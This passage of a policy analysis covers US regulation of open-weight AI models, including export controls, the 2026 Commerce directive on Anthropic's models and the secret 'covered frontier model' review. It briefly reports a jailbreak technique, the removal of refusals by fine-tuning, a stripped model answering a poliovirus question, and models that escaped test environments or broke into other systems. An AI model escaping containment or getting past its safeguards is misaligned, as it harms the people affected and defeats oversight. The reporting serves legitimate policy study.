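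Responsibility could be shared, with developers answering for foreseeable modifications, modifiers for dangers they knowingly create, and hosts for dangers they learn about and can stop. But if a criminal runs the model on a private machine, there is no host to hold responsible, and compensation after a very large disaster could exceed what any of these companies is worth. These limits are the best reason for also having some control before release.

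### What a restriction would cost

Much of the research on modification depends on public weights. Hossain and colleagues could tamper with 21 models, and Qi and colleagues could retest TAR, because they could download the weights. A broad restriction would therefore reduce the evidence about the risk it addresses. Developers could give vetted researchers access instead, but they would then be choosing who examines their work.

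Many other users have no realistic substitute for open-weight models. The Just Security essay points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch. They can adapt an open-weight one to a local language or legal system, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed models.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows that open weights can help defenders and protect privacy. The company wanted to use an AI model to analyse the intrusion, which meant submitting real attack commands. Closed models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Uren reports that the model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending any sensitive data to another company. Developers of closed models could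 loosen safeguards for verified defenders, which would solve the problem of refusals, but defenders would still have to send them sensitive data.

The loss of competition would probably be the hardest to make up for. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, described the leading closed laboratories as a duopoly that wants the government to eliminate its open-source competitors. His opponents could also question the motives of companies that profit from free models, such as chip makers and cloud providers. Commercial interest doesn't make either side wrong about the risks. Still, a rule that made everyone buy from two or three companies would have real economic costs.

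The size of these losses would depend on which models officials restricted. The definition's minimum size would exempt many useful small models. Among models above that size, restrictions might affect only a few a year if officials read "serious risk" strictly, but would affect nearly all the important ones if officials followed NTIA's practice of treating every large foundation model as dual-use.

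Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that open-weight developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level like everyone else. This seems right in principle, but an open-weight developer would have to do nearly all of this work before release. If its tests went badly, the duty to reduce risk would amount to a reason not to publish.

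### Export controls and published information

Export controls are federal rules on what goods, information and technology people may send across the border (Cremean, 2026). Congress provided the current authority for them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations.

The Export Administration Regulations generally exclude published information. Under section 734.7, technology or software is published once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. One purpose of the exclusion is to protect free speech. ECCN 4E091, the short-lived 2025 control on closed weights, also excluded published weights.

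The exclusion has exceptions. Since 2020, for example, it has not applied to certain files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but it would have to identify those models before release and would probably face a lawsuit.

Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who each user is, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. A criminal in Ohio who downloads a model from a server in Virginia isn't exporting anything. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

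Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips used to train and run large models are an obvious one. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that covers, among other things, remote access to computing power in foreign data centres (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI companies. The rule could make it harder for those companies to train their next models, but it doesn't affect weights they have already published.

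### The June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its newest models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to export either model anywhere in the world, or to provide it to any "foreign person" wherever located, including foreign members of its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

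Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two legal grounds, a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation about goods and technology that might reach foreign military-intelligence agencies. Lutnick wrote that such agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

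Anthropic gave its account the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter contained no details of the security concern, but officials apparently believed they had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen the technique uncover a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided that Congress set up a fair and transparent process.

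Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. But the process was unusual. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, declined to confirm this. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said they didn't need to.

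On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). This was a good question. If Anthropic's account is right, Commerce judged Fable 5 by what a user could do after getting past its safeguards, much as section 3(k) applies regardless of safeguards. An open-weight model of equal skill would do worse on that test, because an engineer can remove its refusals for every task at once and no developer can detect it.

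Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick partly relaxed it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he allowed approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On the same day OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for and dealing with security problems, DW reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Legion then dropped its suit, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, so no court decided whether the directive was lawful.

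Remote access to Fable may well not have been an export. Mayer Brown notes that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if they don't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS didn't already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument about foreigners inside the United States. The rules cover the "release" of technology to them, but a person who sends Fable a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights.

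Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's skill by distillation, so giving them access is nearly equivalent to releasing the model. The Harvard essay answers that people can also sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a release of the source code.

Weights are the technology itself, so according to the Harvard essay, giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release. Secret weights therefore fall more clearly under export law than a hosted service does. But once a developer lawfully publishes the weights, section 734.7 normally takes them outside the regulations.

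If Anthropic had published Fable's weights a week earlier, switching off its own service would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded. The settlement would not have worked either, because people who download a model don't have to accept new safeguards. A directive like this could be useful for open weights only before release. It would give officials even less leverage over a company that trains and publishes its models in China.

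### Licensing and free speech

Congress could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing certain weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests modelling this on existing systems such as aircraft certification and the staged approval of medicines. But refusing to certify an aircraft doesn't usually lead to a First Amendment challenge. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs, and American courts are especially hostile to those.

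The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

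Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights, which function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are a special case because they model expressive activity. On that view, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

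Rozenshtein seems to have the stronger argument, since nobody reads 140 gigabytes of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. The argument is incomplete, because nobody can read a music file either, and music is certainly protected. But a music file contains a particular performance that someone chose to record, whereas a model produces answers that nobody composed in advance. A court could reasonably rule either way, and might treat different models differently.

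*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) sensibly recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. Lutnick's directive had none of these protections.

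Section 3(k) would be a poor basis for such a licence. Courts expect officials who license speech to follow narrow and definite standards, so that they can't refuse whatever they dislike. "Serious risk" and "could be easily modified" give officials a great deal of discretion. That discretion hardly mattered when the consequence was a report to the Commerce Department, but it could lead a court to strike down a rule that decides who may publish. A drafter would need a specific test, such as a result that the model must not reach after a fixed amount of hostile fine-tuning.

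### The dispute over Chinese models

The Trump administration has come closest to restricting open weights in its dealings with China. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules within the government against Chinese open-source models. The rules relied on the department's powers over the security of domestic supply chains. Officials also considered publicly warning about Chinese AI laboratories and adding several of them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Axios reports that officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all these plans, along with the draft order on host liability.

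Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived them a year later. Within days of its launch in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, was among those who doubted that copying explained the model's performance, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming copying.

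The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national-security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against them, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role, and that a national framework would be a better response.

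By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing might not achieve much. Commerce listed Z.AI, then named Zhipu, in January 2025, and people could still download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face eighteen months later. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American technology, but it doesn't normally stop Americans from using files the company gives away.

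Five senators argued in a letter of 3 August that the administration's treatment of American models may have made Chinese ones more attractive (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wrote that customers who fear losing access to an American model without warning may choose one that nobody can switch off, and that the share price of one Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the June directive. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the quick reversal showed how hard it is to sustain a restriction while similar capabilities are available elsewhere.

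By the autumn officials and members of Congress were mostly trying to discourage the use of Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters' sources, quoted in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), saw this as a way to reduce reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

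Two days after that report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a joint investigation, which found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. The models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model matches their price and performance. The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees cautioned American companies against using the models. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and penalising illicit copying.

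On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group argued that companies in many sectors benefit from the models, partly through lower costs.

Most of this dispute has little to do with the argument from modification. Hidden flaws, stolen technology and dependence on a rival country are concerns about a model's origin, and they would apply even if nobody could alter it. If an American company published an equally capable model with equally weak refusals, it would raise none of those concerns, but a criminal could misuse it just as easily. Under a disclosure rule, Airbnb's customers would learn that its assistant uses a Chinese model, but not whether anyone had tested what the model could do after fine-tuning.

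## "Covered frontier model": the 2026 term that leaves open weights out

While officials argued over Chinese models, they were also setting up a federal review of the most capable AI models. President Trump ordered the review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review applies to "covered frontier models", the current administration's nearest equivalent to Biden's "dual-use foundation models". People briefed on the review say it doesn't include models with public weights.

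### The June 2026 order

Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision but must consult other officials, including the White House's cyber and science advisers. The wording is unclear on whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on individual models, but the director probably does both.

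Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. These partners may have the model for some time before the public does, and they can use that time to find and fix flaws in important systems. News reports often leave out this step and describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

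Trump also told the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Besides wanting to inspect these models, the government wants defenders to use them, which was not a purpose of Biden's category.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The order sets no minimum size or compute threshold and doesn't mention open weights. An open-weight model with a high enough score could therefore qualify under the order's wording. The officials who wrote the framework excluded open-weight models, and they could presumably reverse that without a new presidential order.

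Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or publishing new models. An essay in Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have created one anyway, because it doesn't invoke a statute that would allow it.

In practice the review may be less voluntary than it sounds. In late June, while officials were still designing it, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the administration cleared a wider launch about two weeks later.

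*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models offline. That is a fair point, at least about closed models.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials presented it to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, but didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document and had no plans to publish it. Everything known about its contents therefore comes from people who were briefed on it, mostly speaking anonymously and partly from memory.

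According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a source told Nolan (2026) the same in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In September, companies were still asking how to tell whether a model was covered. One source told Axios in another *Scoop* that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

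This vagueness may not matter much for the best-known companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), in which China's state news agency summarizes American reporting, says that the framework covers only American models and that people familiar with it expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify. A company slightly behind those three would have more trouble working out whether its models qualified.

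"State-of-the-art" also differs from the threshold in Trump's order because it compares a model with its contemporaries, while a benchmark threshold can stay fixed as models improve. If officials apply the comparison strictly, a model released in 2027 could be better at hacking than any model that worried them in 2026 and still fall outside the framework because other models are better.

The term "closed-source" is also hard to apply because the review takes place before release, when no model has public weights. Officials would have to go by the developer's plans. A developer could skip the review because it intended to publish the weights, then decide not to. It could also offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot AI and Z.AI did with their latest models. It is unclear how the framework would treat either case.

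Axios first reported the exclusion of open models, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it. According to Axios, the framework also contains a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. As described, this protects open models only after release, when officials could do little about them anyway, and not in the weeks before, when a request to delay could still have some effect.

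During review, the government would keep a closed model in a high-security environment and log its use in detail, and employees would have only limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model until the review ends. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This would make the tests more realistic but leave developers less time to fix any problems found in testing.

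### Whether open models will stay outside

Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reports that in mid-July, before the framework was finished, a senior White House official signalled that further executive action might address concerns about Chinese open-source models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told reporters that the June order "includes open-source scanning". He probably meant the order's programme for finding software flaws, since open-source software is different from open-weight models.

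Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the day after the August meeting that officials had told companies they were considering an extension to open-weight models. Xinhua's summary adds that initially exempt open-weight models might have to undergo review if their capabilities made a breakthrough. Neither report gives a score or a date that would trigger the change. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the exclusion would be harder to defend as open models approached the best closed ones at cybersecurity tasks. Two days after that article, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, with its large improvement in hacking.

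The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that there was still no public answer to which models it covers. Officials do not appear to have announced an extension to open-weight models by early December 2026, but they could have changed the unpublished document without telling anyone outside the process. The exclusion is therefore best treated as the last reported position.

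### The 2023 and 2026 definitions compared

The table sets section 3(k) of Biden's order against the 2026 order and the framework as people briefed on it have described it.

| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health, including weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capability in the order; undefined "national security risks" in the framework |
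| Measure | Five conditions in words, including a minimum size | A threshold on a classified benchmark, with no minimum size |
| Publicity | Full text public | Order public, benchmark classified, framework unpublished |
| Legal force | Basis for compulsory reports to the Commerce Department, until January 2025 | Voluntary access for the government, for up to 30 days |
| Modification | Counts if it is easy | Not mentioned in the order; the framework excludes open-weight models |

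The 2026 term covers a much narrower range of dangers. Suppose a closed model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. It would meet section 3(k) through the weapons example, but a cyber benchmark wouldn't identify it. Officials might still count it as a national security risk under the framework, although the order includes no biological test.

A benchmark, however, can give a definite answer, which the wording of section 3(k) rarely could. Officials can also update it as models improve, and it has no minimum size that would exclude small models. Keeping the questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them, but secrecy about the rest of the framework is harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify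 the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on both the left and the right want the framework published. A company left out of the preview can't tell whether its next model is covered, and it can't easily object to a rule it hasn't read. Biden's definition was vague, but anyone could read and argue about it, as SIIA did. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would move this kind of oversight to a civilian framework that she says people could see and question.

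The table simplifies the comparison of legal force. Biden's order led to questions that developers had to answer, but it gave officials no power to delay a release. Trump's review is formally optional, yet OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers have fewer legal duties in 2026 than they had in 2024, but they may have more reason to worry about what officials want.

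Trump's order has no equivalent of either the modification clause or the safeguards sentence. The NSA could remove a model's refusals before testing it, or fine-tune it on hacking tasks, since the order doesn't restrict how the benchmark works. But the order doesn't require this, and because the process is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA does it. The omission may make little difference for a closed model, but it matters much more for models that anyone can alter.

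### Three models under both definitions

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose language model with 300 billion parameters. The model is as good at hacking as any in the world, but it refuses to help criminals. The company sells access and keeps the weights. This model meets Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model because it has the dangerous skill, and under the definition's sentence on safeguards, its refusals don't exclude it. It is also a covered frontier model, unless the NSA has set the threshold above the best current models.

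Suppose the company then publishes the weights. The model's capabilities are the same, so it still meets section 3(k), and the wording of the 2026 order wouldn't treat it differently. But it drops out of the reported framework, even though the only change is that outsiders can now remove its refusals, which makes misuse easier.

A second company publishes a model of the same size that is a year behind at hacking. A skilled engineer could make it dangerous over a weekend with a public dataset and $5,000. On the broad reading of "modified", the model is a dual-use foundation model, because section 3(k) counts what the engineer could easily turn it into. It would qualify under the 2026 order only if the NSA's testers made some of the engineer's changes before scoring it. The framework excludes it because it is open and also because it isn't state-of-the-art.

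| Model | Section 3(k), 2023 | Wording of the 2026 order | Reported framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong closed model | Covered | Covered, if above the threshold | Covered |
| Strong open-weight model | Covered | Covered, if above the threshold | Not covered |
| Weaker open-weight model that is easy to make dangerous | Covered, on the broad reading | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Extending the framework to open models that reach the frontier would cover the strong open-weight model but not the weaker one. Z.AI's rapid improvement of GLM-5.2 shows why leaving out the weaker model could matter, although Z.AI had far more resources than the engineer in the example.

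### Why officials may have left open models out

Officials don't seem to have explained the exclusion in public, so the reasons on offer come mainly from lobbyists, reporters and critics.

The simplest explanation for leaving out open weights is that a voluntary review was never suited to Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer of the public-affairs firm Monument Advocacy made this argument in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He described the framework as a way for companies to cooperate with the government before release, and said that restrictions on the use of Chinese models were a separate fight. This is convincing for Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which have little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. It doesn't explain why officials left out American companies that publish weights and would probably cooperate.

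Another likely reason is that the administration wants more American open models. ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the government's policy to encourage open-source and open-weight AI, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exclusion may reflect the same wish. Nolan also notes that fewer obstacles could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

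But the exclusion may not help American open-weight developers. Some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that have been through a government review, Nolan reports. A bank, for example, might well choose a reviewed model over an unreviewed one, whatever the review involved. Companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI under Biden, thought the framework might also give Chinese developers a "boost" that the administration didn't intend.

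Lobbying probably played some part. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run other companies' models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented the framework, according to Mitchell. The meeting is evidence of the company's access, but not proof that it affected the outcome. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on Chinese open models but "overshot its mark" when it also kept open models out of a safety review.

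### The case for reviewing open models too

MacCarthy mainly argues that a developer's decision to publish a model's weights doesn't remove the model's risks. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake gave the model access to the internet, and it broke into another company's systems and changed them. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and under the reported framework that plan would exempt it from the review. Researchers also reported that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

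The example is hard to rebut. If anything, a plan to publish the weights is a reason for more testing beforehand, because Meta couldn't withdraw the model afterwards. The 30 days could also be more useful for an open-weight model. With a closed model, trusted partners get a head start over other customers, but the developer can still restrict those customers later if something goes wrong. With an open-weight model, the head start may be the only protection.

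Opponents reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because people will remove its safeguards as soon as it is released. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy responds that people can also undo the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That is only partly right, because a closed model's developer can police fine-tuning, and distillation leaves the original model's safeguards in place.

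A better answer is that reviewers could remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it on hacking tasks before scoring it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The score would then measure what attackers could get from the published weights, which would bring the idea behind the modification clause into the 2026 review. Thirty days is probably long enough to remove refusals and do some specialist training, though not to try everything a well-funded group might. The government would also need the weights, or a developer willing to do the fine-tuning for it, and the order refers only to "access".

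MacCarthy wants to ban dangerous models that fail a compulsory review, including open ones. A second objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on files that spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that most people get models from hosting sites or run them on rented machines, both of which American law can reach. The comparison is limited because files are much easier to copy than guns. But if an American developer doesn't publish a model that fails, there are no public copies to chase unless someone steals the weights, so the enforcement problem is mostly with models from abroad.

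A review with the power to block publication would also need limits on the officials running it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants any such restriction, including on open-weight models, to come with public disclosure, access to the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. The current framework has none of these protections, so adding open models without changing it would subject more developers to an unaccountable process. The missing protections are a good reason to fix the process before making it compulsory, but a weaker reason to exclude open models from voluntary tests.

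For foreign models, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, starting with shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wrote in August, the month before the two governments were due to begin talks on AI safety. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if every model, open or closed, had to follow American safety rules to be sold or used in the country, and that exempting open models gives up that leverage. Such a requirement would put some pressure on Chinese companies that earn money from American customers, but less on a developer whose main aim is to spread its models widely, because Americans could still download the weights from servers abroad.
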